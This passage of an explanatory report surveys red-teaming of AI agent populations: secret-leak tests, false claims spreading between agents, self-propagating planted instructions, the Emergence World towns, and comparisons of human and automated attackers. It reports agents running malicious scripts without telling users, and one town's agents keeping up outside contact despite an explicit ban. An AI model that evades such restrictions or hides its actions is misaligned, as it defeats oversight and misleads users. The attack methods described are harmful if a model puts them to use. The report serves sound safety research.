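The overall rates also combine very different results from different models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaked secrets, so the 15% figure depends on which models were included. Nine models are too few to establish TechRadar's conclusion that cheaper models leak more, because the effect of price can't be separated from the effect of the developer or of openly available weights, which the leakiest models have. Content filters cut short the trials of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and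 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, so those two have no complete score, and their results don't show that they resisted the swarm.

AE Studio also asked the agents what they had done. Only 8 of the 43 agents that posted the token told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 told their users unprompted and 109 admitted it when asked. When asked, these agents were more truthful about their actions than Ash was about its deleted secret.

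The counts don't match the headline rates, however. Of the 181 runs, 15% is about 27 and 24% is about 43, but the reported disclosure counts are 43 and 117. The extra cases may come from other runs, but neither TechRadar nor HeadTopics explains the difference. Until someone does, the disclosure figures are better read as rough proportions.

### False claims that outlast the liar

Both of those tests measured how a group affects individual agents. Ruth's problem concerns how agents affect one another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with six live agents in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. They told one agent, the fabricator, to promote a false claim. The other five were "honest" only in the sense that nobody had told them to favour it.

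The researchers wrote 540 false claims, which ranged from highly plausible to impossible. Each claim said that a named, invented thing belonged to a certain category. They also built a small simulated web, which at first held only background pages that didn't mention these things. The fabricator acted first, and then all six agents went through ten rounds. In each round, an agent searched the web, read its neighbours' latest messages, said whether it accepted the claim, and updated its private memory. If it accepted the claim, it also published a supporting article, which other agents could later find and treat as evidence.

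The main measure is reach:

R = honest agents that accept the claim ÷ all honest agents

A second measure, U, is the share of claims that every honest agent accepts. If four of the five accept a claim, R for that claim is 80%, and the claim doesn't count towards U.

When the researchers tested each model on its own, it accepted between 0.0% and 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, average reach was 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Bigger models weren't reliably safer. Within the Qwen family, reach rose from 85.0% for the version with 8 billion parameters to 94.5% for the one with 32 billion. Average reach across the Qwen models was 82.4% even for claims that the researchers classed as impossible.

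The agents also tended to agree with one another. All five GPT-5.5 agents accepted 43.1% of the claims, compared with about 3% expected if each had accepted half of them at random. The agents' influence on one another may explain part of this agreement, but some claims may be convincing enough to persuade any agent that reads them.

The comparison with a lone model shows how much the whole environment matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the attack, because the lone model also had no search results or neighbours. A stricter control would put six honest agents on the clean web and let them discuss the claim. They would probably reject it, but that isn't certain, because populations in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* reached the outcome an attacker would have wanted with no attacker present.

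With five honest agents, going from one fabricator to five raised the lie's reach only from 84.4% to 88.5%. Changing who could message whom barely altered the final reach for most models, but it did change the speed. Among the Qwen models, the last agent to be convinced took an average of 3.73 rounds in a network of two communities, compared with 5.07 when everyone could talk to everyone. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because agents with more neighbours hear more conflicting messages. However, every agent could search the same web, so the lie could reach agents even if the network didn't connect them. The network's layout might matter more on a forum without such a shared source.

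The most important result for Ruth concerns what happens after the fabricator leaves. Yu and colleagues removed it after round 5 but kept its articles and the other agents' memories, then compared these runs with others in which it stayed until round 10. After it left, acceptance moved by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. Keeping it active raised acceptance by at most 2.6 points. So banning Ruth's enemy from the forum after a week might change nothing, because by then the other agents would be keeping the story going.

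The timing limits how far this finding generalizes. By round 5 most agents had already decided, and the fabricator had little left to do. Removing it after the first round might have helped a lot. This part of the study also used only two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The agents also had no evidence against the lie, since the clean web contained nothing about the invented things. When the researchers added articles refuting the claim after the fabricator had left, acceptance fell from 84.4% to 57.1%, and a correction sent directly to every agent brought it down to 27.8%. Telling agents from the start to think independently had much less effect, with acceptance at 79.7%. Ruth's neighbours would have records of their own trades with her agent, which might give them some protection, as the refutations did.

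### Ideas that carry instructions to spread

A false claim spreads if agents find it convincing. An attacker can also plant an item containing an instruction to pass it on. A test on Microsoft Research's platform showed that such an item could spread through a chain of six agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) uses a design that can measure how often such a chain continues.

The experiment uses small groups of assistants, called universes, running on OpenClaw, the framework Shapira and colleagues used. All assistants in a universe run on the same model. At the start, one assistant holds a single planted item and every other file and memory is clean, so any later copy must descend from that item, which nobody could assume about a live forum. A language model checks each saved memory and each file an assistant writes for both the attacker's goal and the instruction to spread it, counting paraphrases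 as copies.

The researchers tuned the attack to each of four models on 12 universes, then tested it twice on each of 36 others, for 72 runs per model. They used new universes because an attack could otherwise score well by fitting only the cases it was tuned on. From the runs, they estimate the chance that the item survives each further step from one agent to the next. One successful chain, like Microsoft Research's, gives only a rough idea of that chance.

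The attack is fitted to each model in advance, so the design measures what a well-prepared attacker could achieve. An attacker who had never tried the model would probably do worse.

### Sixteen days in eight worlds

The experiments so far were short or tightly scripted. Emergence AI, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, gave its agents far more freedom in Emergence World 2, a simulation it released in September 2026. According to Inc. Russia, the company built eight virtual towns of ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth mixed several. The agents earned a digital currency, built tools, kept memories and voted, and they could amend their town's constitution if 70% of the living agents agreed.

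In press accounts, Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven towns, whereas Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, counts eight. Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. The town running Grok 4.3 died out on the fourth day, when all ten agents ran out of energy, so only seven towns remained for the first attack.

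That attack came in three waves between days 4 and 7. The agents first received a link to a malicious page from an unknown sender, then a similar message that seemed to come from another resident, and finally a message with the malicious instructions in its text. In all seven towns, agents recognised the threat and warned the others. Some agents kept interacting with the content anyway, and a few saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the link again.

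A long, closed run is good for finding this kind of delayed harm. As Techno-Science notes, a check straight after the attack could have suggested that the danger had passed. The researchers also knew when they had stopped sending the link, so they could trace the later visit to the agent's memory, whereas on a public forum somebody else might have posted the link again.

On day 10, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator. It said that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town. No town's agents verified the memo before they began acting on it. The Gemini town passed a "heritage preservation" act within 78 minutes, and over the next five days it approved several constitutional amendments, one of which abolished the central bank. Some agents in the DeepSeek town checked the story and published a denial after 2 hours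 and 45 minutes, but the false story kept circulating. The Claude town took two days to deny it publicly.

A third attack exposed agents' private memories to other agents. Techno-Science reports that none of the eight worlds withstood all three attacks, though the Grok town ended before it could be tested against all of them.

The effects of the attacks are harder to establish. The press accounts mention no town that Emergence left alone, so we can't tell whether the Gemini agents would have abolished their central bank without the memo. The speed of the first law makes a link plausible, but an amendment passed five days later could have many causes. The towns also can't serve as controls for one another, because each ran on different models. Most models were tested in only one town, so even the contrast between DeepSeek's quick denial and Claude's slow one could be due to chance.

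The Claude town also did not stay closed. While studying their economy, its agents decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation, so they set up public channels and got replies from four real people. The researchers tried to stop them, but the agents kept their shared goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. When the researchers finally closed the route, the agents took a "vow of silence" and their messages to one another fell by about 81%. This is perhaps the most interesting event in the experiment, and no script would have produced it. But the Claude town had now received outside replies and new rules that the other towns had not, so comparing it with them is much less informative.

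Emergence, like Check Point, has a commercial interest in dramatic results. It also built the environment to expose weaknesses, so the failures show what can go wrong over two weeks but not how often it would in an ordinary workplace.

### Letting a model write the tests

In all these experiments, the researchers had to think of at least the general form of the attack before they could test it. One way to widen the search is to have a language model write the scenarios, as in *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations*.

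In each round, the system picks one or more agents at random from its society of 100 and gives their descriptions to the attacking model, which writes a scenario they can carry out with their tools. An orchestrating model decides who acts next and in what state of mind. Several judge models then score each agent from −2 (unsafe) to 2 (safe), and the lowest score counts. Another model summarises each agent's weaknesses, and the attacking model uses that summary to write the next scenario. The researchers ran 100 rounds for each combination of settings.

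The attacker had three versions. The first received no past scenarios. The second saw all the earlier scenarios for the chosen agents, along with their scores. The third saw successes and failures in separate lists and was told to write more like the successes. With DeepSeek R1 as the attacker and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the target, the share of unsafe agents was 41.0% with no past scenarios, 17.2% with the scored scenarios, and 65.4% with the separate lists.

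The models in this 2025 study are old now, but the variation in its results still matters. Across both attacking models, Claude 3.7's failure rate ranged from 17.2% to 66.6%, depending only on which one wrote the scenarios and how. A single attack success rate therefore depends as much on the attacker as on the target. The study also scores only scenarios designed to elicit unsafe behavior, so it can't show how often the same agents would behave unsafely on an ordinary task.

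An attacker that learns may also try a narrower range of scenarios. When Amazon's Nova Lite wrote the scenarios, learning from past ones made them more alike, and their similarity scores rose from about 0.6 to between 0.72 and 0.85. DeepSeek R1's scenarios stayed varied, with similarity scores around 0.35. Perez and colleagues had the same problem in 2022, when their trained attacker put the word "invisible" into most of its questions.

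Even with automatic generation, researchers still have to foresee the harm, because the judges score agents against a rubric that people wrote, and an unsafe act that the rubric doesn't cover can pass as safe. Failures also have limited time to appear, because the orchestrator ends any unfinished scenario after ten interactions, long before an agent could return to a malicious link two days later.

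## Do human attackers find what simulated attackers miss?

Nearly all direct comparisons between human and automated attackers used a single model or agent. Nobody seems to have given both kinds of attacker the same goal and the same amount of time to attack copies of one population. Against single agents, the best automated attackers of 2026 appear to break more scenarios than crowds of people, although most of the comparisons put one side at a disadvantage.

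These results apply to a population only if winning over the first agent is the hard part of an attack. That was roughly true of the message that six agents on Microsoft Research's platform forwarded to one another, but less true of the smear campaign there, which needed further nudges from the attacker. The contests below test only whether someone can break one agent, and a person who is good at that may be bad at keeping a rumour circulating for a week.

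### Nearly 2,000 people against 22 models

In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan AI ran a public contest with the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which people tried to get AI agents to break their own rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The contest had 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes, and the agents ran on 22 models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour tested.

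Dividing the successes by the attempts gives a rate of 3.4%, but the paper reports an average success rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. If 12.7% is the rate across all sessions, there were about 490,000 sessions, averaging three or four attempts each. The success rate per behaviour is 100%.

Participants also succeeded more often when they planted instructions in something the agent would read (27.1% of sessions) than when they talked to it directly (5.7%). The higher rate is more relevant to populations, where an agent often reads the attacker's words in a forum post or in a message from another agent.

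Gray Swan held a successor contest in late 2025, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* This time all the attacks used planted instructions, and in nearly every scenario an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also hid what the agent had done. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted attempts succeeded. The similarity to the earlier contest's rates of 3.4% and 12.7% is a coincidence, because the models, the goals and the unit counted in the larger total all changed.

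Attackers can also break a model in many scenarios even when few of their attempts succeed. Only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of any model, yet people broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026 and a three-week public bug bounty in which people attack agent software that companies use.

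### From attempts to campaigns

A smaller test by OpenAI shows the effect of repeated attempts. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) hired 127 remote workers to make a model break an instruction that outranked theirs, such as an order never to reveal a PIN. The workers attacked GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5-Mini-R (the same model after training to put higher-ranking instructions first), and a third version of the system that added a monitor to check the model's answers. Workers could revise an attack after seeing it fail, and those who succeeded shared a cash bounty. Each campaign was one worker's attempts at one task.

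If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the *k* attempts in a campaign are independent of one another, then

P(the campaign succeeds) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

because the campaign fails only if every attempt fails. The table applies this formula to the three systems.

| System | Campaigns | Average attempts (*k*) | Success per attempt (*p*) | Campaign success predicted by the formula | Campaign success observed |
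|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 1.5% | 39.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 265 | 52.39 | 0.4% | 18.9% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 0.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% |

More than a third of the workers succeeded at least once, even though only 1.5% of attempts succeeded. The training clearly helped, since workers made more attempts against GPT-5-Mini-R and succeeded less often. The monitor's benefit is less certain. Workers won about 31 campaigns without it and 19 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

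All three predictions are too high. Rounding could explain the third, because a *p* reported as 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which gives predictions from about 6% to 10%. It can't explain the second, where the lowest possible prediction after allowing for rounding is about 17%.

Part of the gap may come from how Guo and colleagues calculated *p*. Campaigns averaged 33 attempts and 36.2% of them succeeded, so if every worker stopped after the first success, the rate would be 1.1% per attempt, not 1.5%. They don't explain the difference. They may have averaged the workers' individual rates, which would give extra weight to workers who succeeded early, or some workers may have continued after succeeding. The lower rates reduce the predictions to about 30%, 11% and 7%. These seem to fit better, but that doesn't show whether attempts are independent, because the lower rates come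 from the campaign results that the formula is supposed to predict.

There are good reasons to doubt that attempts are independent. A person whose first idea fails will often try a variation on it, which is likely to fail for the same reason. People also learn from refusals, so their later attempts improve. And some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the campaigns cannot succeed and the other half have a 3% chance of success at each attempt. The average success rate per attempt is still 1.5%, but after 33 attempts only 32% of campaigns will have succeeded, whereas the formula predicts 39%. After 200 attempts the formula predicts 95%, but the true figure can't exceed 50%. A short test can therefore give a very wrong estimate of how often a more patient attacker would succeed.

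Even a close match between the formula and the result doesn't show that attempts are independent. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a site where people try to break language models in set challenges. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on. They averaged about 32 attempts per challenge, for which the formula predicts a 47% solve rate. But the success rate per attempt ranged from 28.14% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest, and one user made 37,698 attempts. The formula's assumptions are therefore false here, and its prediction is close only because the errors happen to cancel out.

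An attacker can spread the attempts in a campaign over many agents in a population. Suppose Ruth's enemy sends one message to each of the other 24 agents, with a 1.5% chance of persuading each. If the agents respond independently, he has a 30% chance of persuading at least one. If they all run on the same model with much the same instructions, they may instead all respond alike, in which case he has a 1.5% chance of persuading all 24 and otherwise persuades none. The expected number of agents persuaded is 0.36 either way, but the risk to Ruth is very different.

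The agents can also affect one another's chances of being persuaded. One persuaded agent may help persuade the next, or one that refuses may warn the others, as Doug warned Mira. A success rate measured on a single agent doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### People against automated attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) provides some of the strongest evidence in favor of human attackers. It reports that over 500 contest participants together broke every scenario that a fixed set of attacks had failed to break. But the result mainly shows the value of adapting to refusals, which a model can also do.

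In more recent work from Google DeepMind, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) suggest that human red-teaming may be close to saturation, because attacks from the Gray Swan contests now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their automated attacker is a group of sixteen agents that share notes and build on one another's best attempts. It made Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, take an action the user hadn't asked for in 34 of 100 scenarios.

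Only the human attacks in this comparison couldn't adapt, because they were recordings made against other models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against a range of models. None of the attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the attacks that had broken Opus worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. Some attacks failed even against the model they had originally broken. A low success rate for old recordings is therefore weak evidence of how well the same people would do if they could attack the model afresh.

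The human and simulated attackers also had different goals. In the Gray Swan contests, people had to make an agent do something harmful, whereas DeepMind's attacker only had to trigger an irrelevant, usually harmless action. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to separate a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its knowledge of what is dangerous. Comparing the 34% with the contests' rates therefore can't show that machines attack better than people. DeepMind also switched off the defences that normally surround its models.

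OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison. It tested automated attackers on scenarios from the late 2025 contest and compared them with the human participants. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could test its attacks on the target first. The GPT-Red model, which was trained specifically to attack, succeeded in far more scenarios than either the people or GPT-5.5.

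This is strong evidence that automation can match or beat a crowd on this kind of task, though OpenAI was assessing its own attacker. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the contest participants, because they chose which models and scenarios to attack. Some scenarios may have gone unbroken because few people tried them, while an automated attacker can try them all.

On Crucible, users also did better with automation, solving 69.5% of challenges when they used it and 47.6% when they worked by hand. "Automated" here means that a person ran a script, and 187 of the 347 cases that Mulla and colleagues counted as automated also included work by hand. The result therefore compares people with tools to people without them, and provides little evidence about whether a model could replace the person.

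Users also decided for themselves whether to automate. Those who wrote a script may have been more skilled or more determined, and might have done better by hand too. The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to the problem, because it relied heavily on how many requests a user sent. They labelled sessions of ten requests or fewer as manual, so someone who made three half-hearted attempts and left would lower the success rate for working by hand. (Someone who solved a challenge in three messages would raise it.)

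Some newer automated attackers learn from failure much as human attackers do. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) splits the attacker's job into explaining why an attempt failed and writing the next one. When models outside the target's session did both, attacks succeeded on 57.3% of tasks. This rose to 63.2% when the target explained the failure and a separate attacker wrote the next attempt. When the target did both, success fell to 46.2%, partly because it often refused to write an attack on itself.

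The researcher who planted rules in Ash's constitution had likewise learned from Ash's refusals. The automated version has an advantage he lacked, because it questions the target inside the session where the attack failed, with access to whatever reasoning the target produced there. When Kang and colleagues removed that reasoning, the success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. A real attacker would rarely have such access, so the 63.2% may overstate what an outsider could do. The study had no human attackers, so it shows how to improve automation but not whether automated attackers do better than human ones.

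### Which differences have researchers measured?

The clearest measured difference is in persistence. The workers in *IH-Challenge* gave up or succeeded after an average of 33 to 52 attempts, while DeepMind's attacker could make up to 320 per scenario. The share of scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon failed rose from 13% after 150 attempts to 34% by the end. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to attack GPT-5-Mini-R, and the attacker's success rate started low but kept climbing during training. People can be persistent too. In the late 2025 contest, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so the participants as a group showed no sign of running out of ideas.

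There are some measurements of coverage, the share of scenarios an attacker can break, and GPT-Red's result favours automation. But whether humans find more depends heavily on which automated attacker they are compared with. Three weaker Gemini models failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts, whereas Argon attacking a copy of itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios. A tester with only the weaker models might have concluded that no attack could succeed, and if a person had then found one that did, it would have looked like an attack only a human could find.

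Novelty is much harder to judge. To show that people find what machines miss, researchers would need to collect the attacks that each side found with equal effort, sort them by method, and see which methods only one side found. None of the comparisons above does this. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red discovers novel strategies. Their leading example is planted text that the target mistakes for its own reasoning. GPT-Red may well have found a new version of this attack, but people had already used the general idea in the spring 2025 contest. In the late 2025 contest, it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

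People also vary widely in their skill at finding attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found five templates that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. Four of these each came from a single participant, and the most successful worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If the participant who wrote that template had not taken part, the contest might have missed it. A report that people found an attack may therefore mean that one unusually good attacker did, and a red team of ten could easily include nobody that skilled. Trained attacker models can also lack variety, as the one built by Perez and colleagues did.

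Researchers mostly assert that automation is cheaper. Prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack in the spring 2025 contest and less than $5 in the next one, excluding the cost of running the contests and judging the entries. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that type. Once trained, it can attack each new model without anyone recruiting another crowd, so it may be cheaper over many tests. For a single test of a street forum, hiring a few people could easily cost less than building a strong attacker. Automation is not always faster, either. On some Crucible challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who solved them by hand did so about five times as fast as those who used automation.

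The claim that people are better at reading social context matters most for populations and has the least evidence. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate red-teaming datasets, and concluded that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is. An automated attacker built on such datasets could have the same gaps. But the interviews were about how people build tests, and they don't show that human attackers notice what the datasets leave out.

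The late 2025 contest couldn't test this either. Participants saw the conversation so far, planted one piece of text, and couldn't interfere while the agent finished its turn. They had no reputations to exploit and no group of agents whose loyalties they had to work out.

The live tests give examples of attacks but don't compare human attackers with simulated ones. The person who impersonated Chris by switching channels needed some understanding of what Ash would remember. But an agent wrote the friendly questionnaire on Microsoft Research's platform, with a person supplying only the goal, so a model can handle at least some social situations well enough to do harm. It is still a matter of opinion whether a person or a model would be better at choosing which of Ruth's neighbours to approach first, or at knowing when to stop pushing.

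## How do instructions, recruitment and pay change what a red team finds?

Suppose the organisers of a test on Ruth's street ask a human red team to cause any trouble it can, but ask a simulated attacker only to make the other agents refuse Ruth's offers. The people leak bank balances and rig a vote, while the model runs one effective smear. The instructions could explain this difference, so it doesn't show that people are more inventive. People given the model's instructions might have run the same smear and nothing else.

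Feffer and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by changing only what they told the same attacker to do. Researchers know less about the effects of recruitment, pay and time limits, although these also vary greatly between exercises.

### What organisers tell people and models

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found thirteen ways in which instructions vary. One is whether the instructions define harm. Some never do, while others list categories of harm with criteria for each. The table shows how exercises with human attackers tend to differ from those with model attackers on the other twelve.

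| Dimension | Human attackers | Model attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Often one field, such as healthcare | Mostly harm in general |
| Length of instructions | Usually long | From one line to more than 500 words |
| Examples | From none to worked examples of valid and invalid findings | Rare, and usually complete attacks to imitate |
| Expertise | From none to a specialised degree | A role to play, such as "expert", with little explanation |
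| Target and access | Mostly chatbots, through a chat window | Many kinds of system, often through a programming interface |
| Limits on conduct | Rules about what not to do | Often an order to ignore ethical and legal limits |
| Role | Attacking, and sometimes judging the replies too | Usually one job per model |
| Evaluation | Mostly after the attack | Often a score after each attempt, which guides the next |
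| Format of findings | Fairly flexible, sometimes with a template | Strict, so that other software can read it |
| Resources | From 30 minutes to two weeks | A cap on attempts, or a rule for when to stop |
| Timing | Together at an event, or separately online | Usually separate and unattended |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes or an appeal to help AI safety | Reward signals or orders to comply |

Several of these differences could bias a comparison between people and models. A person who has promised not to do damage may stop where a model told to ignore all limits would carry on. A model that gets a score after each failure also has feedback that a person may not have.

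Readers often can't check for such differences. Some reports withhold their instructions because people could misuse them, and others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what instructions the red team had. They suggest describing the instructions along the thirteen dimensions when publishing the exact text would be risky.

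### One attacker and 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues started their experiment with five real sets of instructions written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of specificity, producing 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the most specific added a request for instructions for making a particular poison.

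A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attacks from each set. The same automated procedure refined each attack over repeated attempts. Targeting five open-weights models brought the total to 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model scored the responses from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The success rates below are shares of these refined attacks.

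| Property of the instructions | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Specificity | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The gap for examples is the largest. If a study gave examples to its human red team but not to its simulated attacker, a gap this large would make the humans look about 50% more successful, even if both were equally good.

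The effect of more specific instructions varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. The success rate recovered at the most specific level only for psychological harm, rising from 16.0% to 22.7%. For the other two harms, it fell at each step towards more specific instructions. Attacks aimed at physical harm against GLM-5.2, one of the more heavily guarded targets, succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% of the time with either of the narrower versions.

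Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers the target's refusals, while vaguer attacks get past them. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of how precisely the instructions named a harm from the effect of which harm they named, because the broad and narrower versions differed in both. The broad version defined physical harm to include damage to property, so the attacker could choose something milder, and the narrower versions for loss of autonomy were about copyright.

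The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker still. Only the Anthropic and AI Security Institute templates gave examples, and only the Meta and AI Security Institute templates defined harm. Each comparison is therefore between two templates and three others, which also differ in many other ways, and running more attacks wouldn't fix that. Length has a similar problem, because the researchers measured it after the rewriting instead of setting it themselves. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the templates may explain part of these results.

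The researchers also repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model, and their results only partly support their report that the main patterns held. Length had been the strongest predictor with the open models, but it had no clear effect when they analysed the frontier model alone as a target (chance alone would produce a difference that large about a third of the time). When the frontier model wrote the attacks, the standard tests for examples and definitions were not significant until the researchers removed the part of their statistical model that allowed for other differences between templates. They removed it because five templates are too few to separate those differences from the effects of examples and definitions, but that is also a reason to doubt the effects.

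The paper also compares the importance of the instructions with that of the target. It estimates how much the odds of success typically change from one target to another as

odds factor = e^SD

where SD is the standard deviation between targets, measured in log-odds. For the five open models, SD is 0.273 and the factor is 1.31. The equivalent factor for the kind of harm named in the instructions is 1.24, so Feffer and colleagues conclude that what an exercise focuses on matters nearly as much as which model it tests. But this depends on the targets being similar. With the frontier model included, SD rises to 1.742 and the factor to about 5.7, so the choice between a weak and a strong target can matter far more than the instructions.

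Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the same attacker can get noticeably different results from different instructions, though its estimate of how much any one property contributes is much less reliable.

### Do people respond to instructions in the same way?

The experiment had no human red-teamers, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants. It seems reasonable to infer that instructions matter for people too, but riskier to assume that particular instructions would have the same effects. For instance, Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition of harm may lower success by triggering a safety refusal. If the definition makes the attacking model more cautious, the effect might not occur in people, who could read the definition and carry on. People can also ask the organisers what they meant.

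For *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues gave 225 human red-teamers instructions that a program assembled from parts, such as the rule to break and, for some rules, the demographic group to target. They then sorted conversations from this exercise and two earlier ones by theme. Gender and race bias made up about 25% of the *STAR* sample and 4% of the sample from Anthropic's 2022 exercise. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 1% of *STAR*'s sample and 21% of Anthropic's. Many of *STAR*'s instructions had named a race or gender, while Anthropic's had suggested asking for help with something illegal.

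The exercises also used different people and different models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. But the themes match the instructions closely enough that the instructions are a likely cause.

Weidinger and colleagues also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30% of these were about advice and recommendations, a theme that made up at most 1.3% of any red-team sample. Another 13% were about images and software, which the red teams rarely covered. Many of these complaints may have been about unhelpful answers rather than harmful ones. Still, the three red-team exercises largely missed the subjects that users complained about most, despite including thousands of conversations.

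### Who the attackers are

Zhang (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, lists the kinds of people who do red teaming, including in-house professionals, experts in fields such as medicine and finance, contractors from outsourcing firms, gig workers and unpaid volunteers. Volunteers take part out of interest or to learn, and their skills vary widely.

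Employees know the system well but may not know much about the people who use it. Most have limited training in language, culture, history, law or ethics, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which draws on earlier research. Most testing is also only in English, so it can miss harms that appear in other languages. The same paper notes that most AI experts overlook insider risks, which is a serious gap when testing a population of agents. Ruth's enemy, for example, is an insider because he lives on the street and his agent has as much right to post on the forum as hers.

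Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Some became interested after seeing strangers share ways around a chatbot's safeguards online. Others came to the work through a competition or EU regulation, or because they wanted to improve technical methods. One disliked rewriting prompts because he thought it contributed little to the technology. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

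Twenty of the 22 saw red-teaming as a search through possible prompts, judged by success rates and coverage. Nineteen studied only single exchanges, in which a model receives one message and gives one reply. These tests can't show a lie spreading through a forum, or an agent giving in after a week of friendly messages.

The interviewees also had to decide which harms to include. Ten reused existing datasets and generally adopted their definitions of harm. One favoured prompts about illegal activity as "most important and most straightforward" and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another built a dataset about stigmas and kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

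These interviews provide little evidence about red-teaming inside companies, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited people whose public datasets or papers were widely used, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed to take part. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed a broader group of 17 people in China, including in-house and outsourced red-teamers, engineers and product managers.

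An open call can bring in people with more experience of attacking models. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people, mostly through a public announcement. It asked applicants about their experience of getting round AI safeguards, and its model Claude 3 Opus graded their answers for effort, skill and ethics. This is a sensible way to find people who can break a chatbot, but it doesn't particularly favour people who are good at starting rumours. A red team chosen this way might find technical weaknesses in the street forum but miss the social ones.

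Crowdworkers are easier to recruit in large numbers, but they may not recognise harms that take specialist knowledge to judge, such as dangerous medical advice. For this reason, Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals and fact-checkers assess conversations in their fields. Crowdworkers also may not represent the people a system affects. In earlier studies cited by Weidinger and colleagues, most red-teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, so attacks drawn from their own experience could easily miss harms to other groups.

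Organisers can instead recruit the people most likely to suffer a particular harm. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), the source of the KAIST template, Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are stereotyped as less capable. The participants tried to make chatbots express that stereotype. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in competitive neighbourhoods wanted tutors from prestigious universities, and built an attack around a parent mocking a tutor after an interview.

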